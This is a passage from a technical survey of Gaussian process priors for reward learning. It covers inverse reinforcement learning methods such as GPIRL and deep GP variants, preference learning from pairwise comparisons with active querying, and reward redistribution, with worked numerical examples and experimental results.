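| FSP-Laplace | 8.90 | −6,015 | 0.0169 | 0.28 |
| Function-space variational inference | 38.38 | −13,595 | 0.0184 | −35.27 |
| Laplace with a weight prior | 28.26 | −16,140 | 0.0320 | −126,845 |
| Gaussian process | 35.66 | −2,124 | 0.0131 | −0.51 |

On ocean currents, the network with a weight prior had roughly twice the squared error of FSP-Laplace but a far worse log-likelihood, so most of the gap in log-likelihood came from error bars that were much too narrow. The Gaussian process had the lowest squared error on currents and the best log-likelihood on carbon dioxide, where all the neural networks underestimated the noise. The chosen function-space prior clearly helped the networks, but a network may not be needed when a good kernel exists and the dataset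 is small enough.

Image classification is a harder test because nobody has a well-founded kernel for images. Cinquin and colleagues report accuracies of 98.9% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 90.9% on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), which match the best of the other methods. They also tested whether the model's uncertainty could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. When trained on FashionMNIST, the model did this 99.4% of the time with images of handwritten Japanese characters as context points, but only 79.7% of the time with random noise, about the same as the 80.1% of the ordinary Laplace approximation. The kernel's advantage in this test therefore depended on having realistic unfamiliar images to use as context points.

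The last experiment, on Bayesian optimisation, is the closest to how people use reward models. A Bayesian optimisation algorithm searches for the highest value of an unknown function by fitting a model, trying a promising input and updating the model with the result. FSP-Laplace found higher values faster than the ordinary Laplace approximation on problems with few input dimensions and performed about as well on problems with many. Unlike a system that trains against a fixed reward model, however, the search received the true value of every input it tried, so it could correct estimates that were too high.

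None of these experiments used a reward model. The training objective could use the Bradley–Terry loss, though each comparison would involve the network's output at two inputs. Text would be harder to handle, because the modeller would need a suitable kernel and context points that resemble the answers an optimiser might later find. Cinquin and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian process priors are at a natural disadvantage in high-dimensional spaces, where explicit prior knowledge is hard to state, and that it is still unclear how to find good priors there.

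## The case for Gaussian process rewards learned from demonstrations

Gaussian process priors are easiest to justify when a reward depends on a few meaningful quantities, such as a car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, as is often the case in inverse reinforcement learning. Levine, Popović and Koltun took advantage of this in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), which introduced the GPIRL algorithm. They argued that earlier methods gave the reward function either too little freedom or too much.

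### Between rigid and unrestricted rewards

Most earlier methods assumed a reward linear in hand-picked features, $r(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. This simplifies learning because two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward whatever the weights, so a learner only has to match the expert's totals. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still sets out the problem this way.

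A linear reward cannot represent interactions between its features. Suppose a driver likes to go fast but slows down near police cars. Let $x_1$ be 1 when the car is speeding and $x_2$ be 1 when a police car is near. Under the reward $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, speeding adds $w_1$ whether or not a police car is near, so no choice of weights can reward speeding in one case and penalise it in the other. The modeller could add the product $x_1 x_2$ as a third feature, but would have to know in advance that this interaction matters.

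The opposite approach gives every state its own reward and chooses the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable. A 32-by-32 grid then has 1,024 separate rewards. They may fit the expert's behaviour on that grid very well, but they provide no prediction for a different one, because they aren't tied to anything the two grids share.

Like linear methods, GPIRL makes the reward a function of the features, but it allows that function to have any shape. The Gaussian process prior makes simple shapes more probable, so the algorithm chooses a complicated reward only if it fits the demonstrations much better than a simple one.

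### How GPIRL scores a reward

Only the reward is unknown. The algorithm must be given the states, the actions, the probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

It also needs a model of the expert. Levine and colleagues use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the total reward the expert can expect after taking it:

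$$P(a \mid s) = \exp\left(Q(s,a) - V(s)\right)$$

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $Q$ in place of the reward. The expert therefore acts almost deterministically when one action is much better than the others and almost randomly when they are about equally good. An occasional mistake makes the demonstrations less likely under the true reward but doesn't rule that reward out. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is the sum of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ over all the observed steps.

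GPIRL then looks for rewards $u$ at a selected set of inputs, called inducing points, along with the kernel's settings $\theta$. It fills in the reward at every other state with the Gaussian process's posterior mean, $r = K_{ru} K_{uu}^{-1} u$, where $K_{uu}$ holds the kernel values among the inducing points and $K_{ru}$ those between all states and the inducing points. Apart from a constant, the quantity it maximises is

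$$\log P(D \mid r) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^\top K_{uu}^{-1} u \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2} \log |K_{uu}| \;+\; \log P(\theta)$$

The first term measures how well the reward explains the demonstrations. The second is half the squared kernel norm from the previous section, so it penalises rewards that vary in ways the kernel makes unlikely. The third penalises flexible kernels, which spread their probability over many reward functions. The last is a prior on the kernel's settings.

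For example, if two inducing points are one lengthscale apart and the prior variance is 1, rewards of 1 and 1 incur a penalty of 0.62, while rewards of 1 and −1 incur a penalty of 2.54. With the same kernel, the algorithm scores the opposite rewards higher only if they make the demonstrations at least 6.8 times as probable.

GPIRL returns the most probable $u$ and $\theta$ it can find. It also sets the variance of the remaining rewards to zero, because otherwise the likelihood has no closed form. The result is a single reward function without error bars, so GPIRL uses the Gaussian process to choose among rewards but not to measure uncertainty.

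### Inducing points

The algorithm has to rebuild and invert $K_{uu}$, the covariance matrix of the inducing points, at every step of the optimisation. Inversion time grows with the cube of the number of inducing points rather than the number of states, so using a small set keeps it short. The time needed to fill in the other rewards grows linearly with the number of states.

Levine and colleagues use every state the expert visited as an inducing point, and add random states to reach a desired number. Sixteen paths of eight steps visit at most 128 of the 1,024 squares on a 32 by 32 grid. Inverting a 128 by 128 matrix takes roughly 1/512 of the time needed for the full one. In principle, the number of points needed depends on the complexity of the reward, and two well-placed points are enough for a reward with two constant regions. But nobody knows the regions beforehand, so in practice the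 points have to cover the range of feature values.

### Relevance weights

The kernel gives each feature $k$ its own weight $a_k$:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k a_k (x_k - x'_k)^2\right)$$

Each weight equals one divided by the square of that feature's lengthscale, so the reward ignores any feature with a weight of zero. GPIRL learns the weights from the demonstrations and subtracts $\sum_k \log(1 + a_k)$ from its objective. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 costs 0.69 under this penalty, but raising it from 10 to 11 costs only 0.09. This favours a few features with large weights over many with small ones. (Whether such weights explain a reward to a human reader is a separate question.)

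Learning the weights creates a problem that ordinary Gaussian process regression does not have. In regression the data fix the outputs, but in GPIRL the outputs are rewards, which are learned along with the weights. Optimisation could set every reward to zero and shrink all the relevance weights. This would concentrate the prior on constant rewards and make the term $-\tfrac{1}{2} \log |K_{uu}|$ grow without limit. A zero reward fits the demonstrations poorly, because it makes all five actions in a grid equally likely and gives 128 observed steps a log-likelihood of −206. But that loss is finite, so the unlimited gain would outweigh it and optimisation would lead to the useless all-zero reward.

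Levine and colleagues make two changes to prevent this. They treat the positions of the inducing points as slightly noisy, which adds 0.01 to the expected squared difference between any two points on every feature. This keeps two points from becoming exact duplicates as long as at least one feature matters. They also subtract $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_{uu}^{-2})$, which becomes very large when the kernel makes two rewards almost perfectly correlated. For two points with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the determinant term adds about 2 to the objective and the penalty subtracts about 5,000.

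### Rewards with sharp steps

The basic kernel favours smooth rewards, but many tasks have thresholds. For example, being two car-lengths from a police car may matter a great deal, while the difference between 20 and 40 car-lengths doesn't matter. A single lengthscale cannot suit both ranges.

GPIRL's warped kernel passes each feature through an S-shaped curve before comparing inputs:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(x - m)/c\right)}$$

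The algorithm also learns the centre $m$ and width $c$. Suppose $m = 3$ and $c = 0.2$. The curve then maps distances of 2.5 and 3.5 to 0.08 and 0.92, and distances of 4 and 8 to 0.99 and 1.00. With a relevance weight of 10, the prior correlation between the rewards at 2.5 and 3.5 is only 0.03, but between those at 4 and 8 it is above 0.999. The reward can therefore change abruptly around 3 and stay flat further out. Because the curve transforms only the inputs, the reward can still either rise or fall near the centre.

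The warped kernel is harder to fit. When $c$ is small, small changes to $m$ barely affect the objective, so an optimiser that has narrowed the step in the wrong place may never move it. Levine and colleagues restart the search from several random settings.

### The grid and driving experiments

The main test is objectworld, a simulated 32 by 32 grid with objects placed at random, each with an inner and an outer colour. The agent can stay put or step in one of four directions, with a 30% chance of moving in a different random direction. The true reward is positive within three squares of the first outer colour and two squares of the second, negative within three squares of the first alone, and zero elsewhere. The inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. With 12 colours there are 24 distance features, only two of which affect the reward.

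The learners received between 4 and 128 example paths of length 8. Levine and colleagues scored each learned reward by its expected value difference, which is the true reward earned by the best policy under the true reward minus the true reward earned by the best policy under the learned reward. A score of zero means that the two policies earn the same true reward.

They compared GPIRL with maximum-entropy learning of linear rewards, with a variant that encourages sparse weights, and with FIRL, their own earlier method that constructs features and assumes an optimal expert. With 16 or more examples, GPIRL's rewards consistently performed as well as the true reward. With 32 examples, they still did so as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. FIRL learned an overly complicated reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal. The simplicity terms in GPIRL's objective are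 meant to prevent this.

The comparison with the linear methods is the most informative. The simulated demonstrations came from the maximum-entropy model, which gave every method that assumed this model an advantage over FIRL. The linear maximum-entropy learner shared this advantage and still did worse, which suggests that the form of its reward was the cause. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expect both approaches to perform similarly when the modeller already has good linear features.

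They also tested each reward on new grids with the objects in different places, four in the paper and ten on Levine and colleagues' conference poster. This transfer test matters most because a learner can do well on the original grid for the wrong reason. If a distractor lies next to the objects the expert sought, a reward for approaching the distractor produces the right behaviour there. Moving the objects shows whether the learner has made this mistake. The prior also matters more on a new grid, where there are no demonstrations to correct it.

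In the highway task, the agent drives on a three-lane road at up to four times the speed of traffic. The true reward favours going as fast as possible, but not more than double the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features and between 2 and 64 simulated demonstrations, GPIRL was modestly better than earlier methods on the original road and much better on new roads. The earlier methods had learned rewards that depended on the wrong features but still worked on the original road.

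People also demonstrated the police task, and the learners received 2, 4, 8 or 16 of their drives. The human drivers were not optimal, but Levine and colleagues report that GPIRL recovered the intended policy more accurately than the other methods. It did about as well as with simulated demonstrations, which they take as evidence that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. This support for the method is narrow because, according to the project page, the drivers were demonstrating a rule that the researchers had written. The test therefore covers clumsy driving but not people whose preferences are unknown. The new roads also had the same kinds of vehicles and features as the old ones.

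### Preferences between actions

Qiao and Beling developed another Gaussian process method at about the same time and presented it at the 2011 American Control Conference. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012), they treat each observed choice as a set of comparisons. If the expert moves north when five actions are available, the choice produces four preference edges, one from north to each rejected action. If the expert sometimes moves north and sometimes east from the same state, a two-way edge records that those actions are about equally good.

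Each action has its own reward function, with its own independent Gaussian process prior. The probability of an edge from action $a$ to action $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid s) = \Phi\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the noise level. A difference of one $\sigma$ in $Q$ gives a 76% chance of preferring the better action. A two-way edge contributes $\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(Q(s,a) - Q(s,b))^2\right)$, which is largest when the two values are equal.

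Qiao and Beling assume that the expert will keep following the observed policy, which makes $Q$ linear in the rewards. For fixed kernel settings, finding the most probable reward is then a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Choosing the kernel settings is a separate step without this guarantee.

They also describe a simpler version for a small world where the optimal action in every state is known. Among the rewards that make the observed actions optimal, it picks the one closest to the prior mean, with distance measured using the prior covariance. The choice of mean is important because multiplying a reward by a small positive number leaves the same actions optimal. If the mean is zero, the optimiser therefore shrinks the reward towards zero everywhere unless other constraints prevent it.

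Qiao and Beling's two methods and Ng and Russell's linear method all recovered rewards that reproduced the expert's policy on small grids with complete policies. On a 30 by 30 grid, reinforcement learning took 35 seconds to find that policy with the Gaussian process reward and 75 seconds with the linear one. Qiao and Beling suspect that their rewards give more guidance along the way. They also learned rewards from only some of the behaviour and tested them on 1,000 new grid problems. The Gaussian process reward led the agent to the teacher's goal more often, especially when there were few observations.

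In another test, an underpowered car had to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The learner saw the expert's actions in only half of the states and predicted the reward in the others. The resulting policy performed about as well as the expert's. These results are encouraging, but the tests were less demanding than Levine and colleagues' transfer tests, because the grid score counts only whether the agent reaches the goal and the comparison includes just one older method.

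### When the given features are wrong

GPIRL can discard irrelevant features and learn a reward that depends nonlinearly on the relevant ones, but it assumes that states with similar values on the relevant features have similar rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) tests a case where this is false. In its "binary world", every square is red or blue, and a state's features are the colours of the squares in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The reward is +1 if exactly four are blue, −1 if exactly five are blue, and 0 otherwise.

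Changing one square from red to blue can therefore turn the best reward into the worst. Two neighbourhoods that differ in eight of their nine squares can also both earn +1. No set of relevance weights fixes this, because all nine features matter equally and the reward depends on their sum.

Jin and colleagues add a layer, so that one set of Gaussian processes maps the given features to a few hidden features and another Gaussian process maps those to the reward. The model learns both mappings from the demonstrations. In the binary world, it could place all neighbourhoods with four blue squares close together in the hidden space, where a smooth reward is a reasonable assumption. In their plots, states with the same reward cluster in the hidden space but are mixed together in the original feature space.

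Both GPIRL and the deep version performed satisfactorily on the original binary world, but the deep version did much better on new ones. It also had lower expected value differences on objectworld and the highway task, and its policies were the least likely to speed near police. Jin and colleagues argue that deep Gaussian processes need less data than deep networks, which makes them suitable for learning from a few demonstrations. But their comparisons include no neural-network reward, so they don't test this claim. The learner also began with nine clean colour readings, and discovering that their sum matters is much easier than finding useful features in camera images.

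With the extra layer, the model's likelihood has no closed form, so Jin and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. They propagate some uncertainty through the hidden features during training, but use point estimates for the reward at the inducing points and for predictions in new worlds.

### Cost, local optima and known dynamics

Inducing points are a good answer to the cubic scaling that critics of these methods often raise first. For $n$ states and $K$ inducing points, Jin and colleagues reduce the computation from order $n^3$ to order $nK^2$. But the algorithm must also solve for $V$ every time it tries a new reward, which requires planning across the whole world, and inducing points do not remove that step.

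Local optima are a harder problem. Random restarts worked in the GPIRL experiments, but Levine and colleagues expect more complex kernels to need better optimisation methods. Qiao and Beling's convex formulation removes local optima when optimising the rewards, but not when optimising the kernel settings.

The largest practical restriction is that the method requires knowing $T$. A programmer can write down the dynamics of a grid world, but few people can do this for a robot handling soft objects. Later researchers avoided this requirement by estimating the likelihood from sampled behaviour, and some used this approach to train neural-network cost functions on real robots.

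*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) breaks the problem into standard prediction tasks. A classifier first estimates the probability that the expert takes each action in each state. Under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of that probability equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so it shows how the actions in a state compare but not the state's overall value. The modeller supplies the missing information with a constraint, such as a known reward for one action, and a regression then recovers $Q$ and the reward. The method's error guarantees do not depend on a particular type of model, so a Gaussian process could do the regression. Its kernel would then again determine the reward where data are scarce.

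### Extensions up to 2026

Experts mostly avoid bad states, so their demonstrations contain little information about how bad those states are. Lee, Choi and Oh addressed this in 2016 by adding demonstrations of what not to do. Their generative model gives each demonstration a proficiency value, which can make it a positive or a negative example, and represents the reward with a modified Gaussian process.

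Levine and colleagues had also suggested two uses for the variance that GPIRL ignores. A cautious agent could avoid states whose reward is uncertain, and a learner could ask the expert for demonstrations in those states. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the second idea for Bayesian methods in general. One of its rules picks the starting state $s_0$ from which the expert's path $\tau$ should reveal most about the reward:

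$$\mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s_0}\left[\log p(\tau \mid r, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0, D)\right]$$

Suppose two rewards are equally plausible. If both predict that the expert will turn left from some state, a demonstration there does not help distinguish them. If one predicts left with certainty and the other right, a single demonstration shows which is correct and provides one bit of information. The rule may still select states that the agent has already learned to avoid, so the paper recommends a different rule when the aim is good behaviour rather than recovering the reward itself.

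Other recent work keeps the maximum-entropy model of the expert and changes the assumption about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the full set of rewards that explain a policy and chooses among them with priors that favour sparse or low-rank rewards. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, so a prior that favours sparsity suits a task with one goal better than a smooth prior. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the linear reward with one based on the distance between a state's features and a learned set of parameters. Researchers have also designed kernels that treat rewards as identical when they lead to the same policy, which is part of the case for invariance.

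Objectworld is still in use. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use a 10 by 10 version to study demonstrations from several experts who want different things. They place a prior over the number of expert types and the weights of each type's linear reward. They preferred this approach to a Gaussian process reward because it infers the number of types, splits easily across processors, and remains manageable on grids where they can check the answer. The method assigned every demonstration to the right expert when there were two types. With three, it found the right number of types but misassigned many demonstrations.

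The benchmark was part of the problem. Its default grid contained no blue objects, although one of the simulated experts was supposed to like blue, and only one of 20 other random grids contained all three of the required colours. Randomly generated grids can leave part of a reward untested, which is a reason to check transfer results on grids designed to separate the competing explanations.

Gaussian processes remain an option in this field, but their limits are familiar. In *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) list the difficulty of choosing a kernel, the computation required for large datasets and the amount of data needed when inputs have many dimensions. They expect Bayesian neural networks to ease the last two problems.

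## The case for Gaussian process rewards learned from comparisons

Asking people to compare two options avoids some of the difficulties of learning from demonstrations. Nobody has to operate the robot, and the learner can calculate the probability of a choice without modelling how actions change the world. Demonstrations can also misrepresent what people want. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020) cites research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. But each comparison provides at most one bit of information, so the prior has to supply more of the reward function.

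### A hidden reward behind the choices

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced the standard model. Every item $x$ has a reward $f(x)$ that nobody observes, and $f$ has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. When a judge compares two items, independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each reward, and the judge picks the item with the higher noisy value. The probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ is then

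$$P(a \succ b \mid f) = \Phi\left(\frac{f(a) - f(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

This is the probit likelihood, which Qiao and Beling later used for choices between actions. Benavoli and Azzimonti explain that Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model instead. After rescaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

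Only the size of the rewards relative to the noise matters, so Chu and Ghahramani fix the prior variance of each reward at 1 and learn the noise level $\sigma$ from the data.

The most probable rewards minimise

$$S(f) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \Phi(z_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, f^\top K^{-1} f$$

where $z_k$ is the scaled difference in reward between the chosen and rejected items in comparison $k$, and $K$ is the prior covariance matrix of the items. Chu and Ghahramani prove that this is a convex problem, like Qiao and Beling's. The running time grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, however many comparisons there are. This is convenient when people compare the same few items repeatedly, but less so when every question involves two new ones.

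### Approximating the posterior

The posterior is skewed rather than Gaussian, because each choice multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve that removes more probability from one side than from the other.

Suppose items $a$ and $b$ are so far apart that their rewards are independent under the prior, the total noise variance $2\sigma^2$ is 1, and a judge picks $a$ over $b$ once. The table compares the exact posterior for $f(a) - f(b)$ with two approximations.

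| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that $b$ is better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 0.92 | 1.07 | 20% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.77 | 1.03 | 23% |
| Expectation propagation | 0.92 | 1.07 | 20% |

Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which puts the mean at the posterior's peak. This is too low here because the posterior's longer right tail pulls the true mean above the peak. Expectation propagation replaces the factor for each choice with a Gaussian and adjusts these Gaussians to match means and variances. It gets both exactly right for a single comparison, but with many comparisons it has to go through the factors repeatedly and is no longer exact. Bıyık and colleagues describe expectation propagation as more accurate than the Laplace approximation but slower, and choose Laplace for speed.

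Another option is to sample from the posterior. With the probit likelihood, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process, an asymmetric variant of the ordinary one, and Benavoli and Azzimonti sample from it efficiently without rejecting any draws. For other likelihoods, they suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is more general but usually slower.

To predict a new comparison, the model adds its uncertainty about the rewards to the judge's noise:

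$$P(a \succ b \mid D) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + v_a + v_b - 2c_{ab}}}\right)$$

Here $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the posterior means, $v_a$ and $v_b$ the posterior variances, and $c_{ab}$ the posterior covariance. In the example, the Laplace approximation gives a 70% chance that the judge would pick $a$ again, and the exact answer is 73%. Using the Laplace mean without the posterior variances and covariance would give 78%.

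Chu and Ghahramani choose the noise level and the kernel's settings by maximising the probability of the observed choices, averaged over all the reward functions in the prior. This averaging prevents the collapse that GPIRL needed extra penalties to avoid. If the kernel allows only constant rewards, each choice has a probability of one half, so 20 choices have a probability of about one in a million. A kernel that explains the choices will give them a much higher probability.

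### What smoothness implies for comparisons

Choices depend only on differences in reward, so the prior variance of a difference is more informative here than the variance of a single reward. It is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[f(a) - f(b)\right] = k(a,a) + k(b,b) - 2k(a,b)$$

The table uses a squared-exponential kernel with variance 1 and lengthscale 1. The last column gives the probability, averaged over the prior, that a judge with total noise variance 1 picks the better item.

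| Distance between items | Variance of the difference | Standard deviation | Judge picks the better item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.48 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.89 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.729 | 1.31 | 79% |
| 3 | 1.978 | 1.41 | 80% |

Under a smooth prior, similar items probably have nearly equal rewards. This assumption is reasonable for two drives that differ slightly in speed, but poor when a small edit changes the reward greatly. A reward gap of 1 between items 0.1 lengthscales apart is a ten-standard-deviation event under the prior, so inferring it would take a great many consistent choices or a shorter lengthscale.

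The kernel also determines how much one comparison affects another. The prior covariance between two differences is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[f(a) - f(b),\, f(c) - f(d)\right] = k(a,c) - k(a,d) - k(b,c) + k(b,d)$$

Suppose items lie on a line and a judge prefers the item at 1 to the item at 0. The reward difference between 1.5 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0.71 with the difference between 1 and 0, so the model predicts an improvement there too. The correlation falls to 0.10 for the difference between 2 and 1, and to −0.44 for the difference between 3 and 2. The model therefore predicts that a person who prefers more of something at first will prefer less of it later. Few modellers intend this assumption, which comes from the prior's tendency to return to its mean. With a linear kernel, the correlation would be 1 for all three pairs.

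Some researchers use this covariance to model the comparison itself as a function of two items, which turns preference learning into ordinary classification. Other kernels on pairs allow cycles, in which someone prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. Benavoli and Azzimonti discuss both and note that learning transitivity from comparisons alone takes a lot of data. A model that allows cycles also has no single reward for an optimiser to maximise.

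### The missing constant

Comparisons cannot determine the reward's additive constant, and this also affects the error bars. For two items with equal prior variance, $f(a) - f(b)$ is independent of $f(a) + f(b)$, so comparing them gives no information about their average. If the items are one lengthscale apart, the average has a standard deviation of 0.90 however many times the judge compares them. The posterior variance of a single reward can therefore stay large even when the comparisons have provided all the information needed for choosing. The variance of differences is a better measure of what remains to be learned.

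Bıyık and colleagues remove the constant by assuming that the reward is zero at some reference point $x_0$. Their kernel becomes

$$\tilde{k}(x, x') = k(x, x') - k(x, x_0)\, k(x', x_0)$$

They argue that this adds no assumption, since the constant has no effect on preferences. The model can still represent the same preferences, but their prior probabilities change. The difference in reward between $x_0$ and a distant item has variance 2 under the original prior and variance 1 under the new one. A modeller who wants to keep the original probabilities could instead define a new reward $f(x) - f(x_0)$ and use its covariance.

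### Choosing the next question

Each answer gives at most one bit of information, so it helps to choose the questions well. Chu and Ghahramani suggested selecting comparisons by their expected information gain but left this for future work. Bıyık and colleagues developed this approach for robots.

They describe each trajectory $\xi$, meaning a complete run of the robot, by a short list of features $\Psi(\xi)$, such as average speed and the smallest distance to another car. The reward is $f(\Psi(\xi))$, with a Gaussian process prior on $f$. The robot shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. To choose the pair, the algorithm maximises

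$$H(q \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{f \mid D}\left[H(q \mid f)\right]$$

where $q$ is the answer and $H$ is its entropy in bits, which is 1 for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is large when the model cannot predict the answer. The second is small when the person would be sure of it whatever the true reward function is. This is the same principle as choosing a starting state for the most informative demonstration, applied to questions.

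Before any data is collected, and with the noise level used above, a question about two distant trajectories yields 0.41 bits of information on average. This falls to 0.24 bits when the trajectories are one lengthscale apart and about 0.005 bits when they are 0.1 lengthscales apart. The model cannot predict the answer in any of these cases, but the person cannot answer reliably when the trajectories are almost the same. Comparing a trajectory with itself yields no information, and Bıyık and colleagues point out that some earlier methods for choosing questions could select such a comparison.

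The method was tested in two simulations, Driver and Tosser. Driver has four features: distance to another car, speed, heading and distance from the centre of the lane. In Tosser, a robot hits a falling capsule towards a basket, and the features are how far the capsule travels and how often it flips. Simulated people gave noisy answers to up to 200 questions, based on a random linear or quadratic reward. Each experiment was run five times.

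When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process learned it better than a linear model that also chose informative questions. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Informative questions also beat random ones, though this result depends partly on the test set. In most randomly generated trajectories the car barely moved, so Bıyık and colleagues selected a varied set for testing. They acknowledge that random questions can look as good or better when such trajectories dominate the test set.

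### Ten people and a golfing robot

In the user study, ten people aged 19 to 28 taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave the eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and learned a reward from only the speed and angle of its shots. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test. They then rated the best shot under each learned reward on a scale from 1 to 9.

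| Method | Test accuracy | Rating of the shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, informative questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, informative questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The first method was significantly better than each of the others on both measures. Learning a usable reward from 15 answers is impressive. The ratings are more convincing evidence than the accuracy, because the test contained only 50 answers in total and the difference was 37 correct predictions against 31.

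The comparison with the linear model is one-sided, because a reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme shot and can never peak at a target in the middle. The comparison between the two Gaussian processes is fairer and shows that the choice of questions matters. With random questions, the Gaussian process predicted no better than the linear model.

### What the journal version added

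Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a harder simulation called Swimmer. They used ten averages of the robot's raw states and actions instead of designed features. The Gaussian process still did better than the linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was behind after 200 questions, though still improving. They attribute this to the larger number of features, and suggest keeping both models and updating a belief about which is right. A simple alternative would be to add a linear kernel to the smooth one, so that the prior covers a linear trend plus smooth departures from it.

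They also considered users who only want the best trajectory and do not care how two bad ones compare. For these users, every question includes the trajectory with the highest posterior mean reward, and the algorithm chooses only the other option. They compared this variant with the original method, random questions and Thompson sampling, which chooses the other option by drawing one reward function from the posterior and finding its best trajectory. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the one the model ranks highest, over 50 runs.

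On Tosser, all the methods except random questioning performed about equally well. On Driver, the new variant reduced regret fastest at first, but the original method eventually did better, probably because it also explored regions that the variant had ruled out. On Swimmer, the variant had the lowest regret throughout the 200 questions. The true rewards in these tests were drawn at random from the model's own prior, so every method had the advantage of a correct prior, which isn't guaranteed with real preferences.

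Speed is a serious limitation of the original method. With 1,000 stored trajectories, choosing a question from the nearly 500,000 possible pairs took about 83 seconds, so choosing 200 questions would take more than four and a half hours. The variant took 0.12 seconds per question. Bıyık and colleagues contrast their data needs with those of neural reward models, which they say typically require tens of thousands of comparisons, but they did not test a neural model on the same tasks.

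### Scores for whole trajectories

Sometimes the only feedback is a total score at the end, and the learner has to work out how much each step contributed. The usual method trains a network $\mu(s,a)$ so that its predicted rewards for each step add up to the total. Many different allocations give the same sum, so the prior matters here too.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, note that the rewards of consecutive steps are often correlated. They give the step rewards a Gaussian process prior with the network as its mean function and a kernel over states and actions. Since nobody observes the individual rewards, they construct a target for each step $i$ from the total score $R$ by subtracting the network's predictions for all the other steps:

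$$\tilde{r}_i = R - \sum_{t \neq i} \mu_t$$

They then maximise the Gaussian likelihood of these targets. The conventional squared-error method is the special case with uncorrelated steps and no observation noise.

The construction has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Subtracting $\mu_i$ from its target leaves $R - \sum_t \mu_t$, so the error is the same number at every step. If $e$ is this shared error, $K$ the kernel matrix for the steps and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance, the training signal is

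$$e\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The kernel can only decide how to divide one error among the steps. Suppose a trajectory has two nearly identical steps and one unrelated step, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1. The weights are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.91, so the two similar steps together count for about as much as the single one.

Conditioning a Gaussian process directly on the total does the opposite. The posterior has a closed form because a sum of jointly Gaussian rewards is also Gaussian. With a prior mean of zero and a noise-free total of 3, the expected rewards of the same steps are 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6. The similar steps get more credit because their rewards tend to be high together. Xiao and Yu's network partly offsets the difference, because training it on one step also changes its prediction for similar steps.

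The shared error also affects the lengthscale. For fixed variances, the likelihood is highest when all the steps are perfectly correlated, whatever the true rewards are, because perfect correlation best explains an error that never varies. A learned lengthscale is therefore weak evidence about how smooth the reward is.

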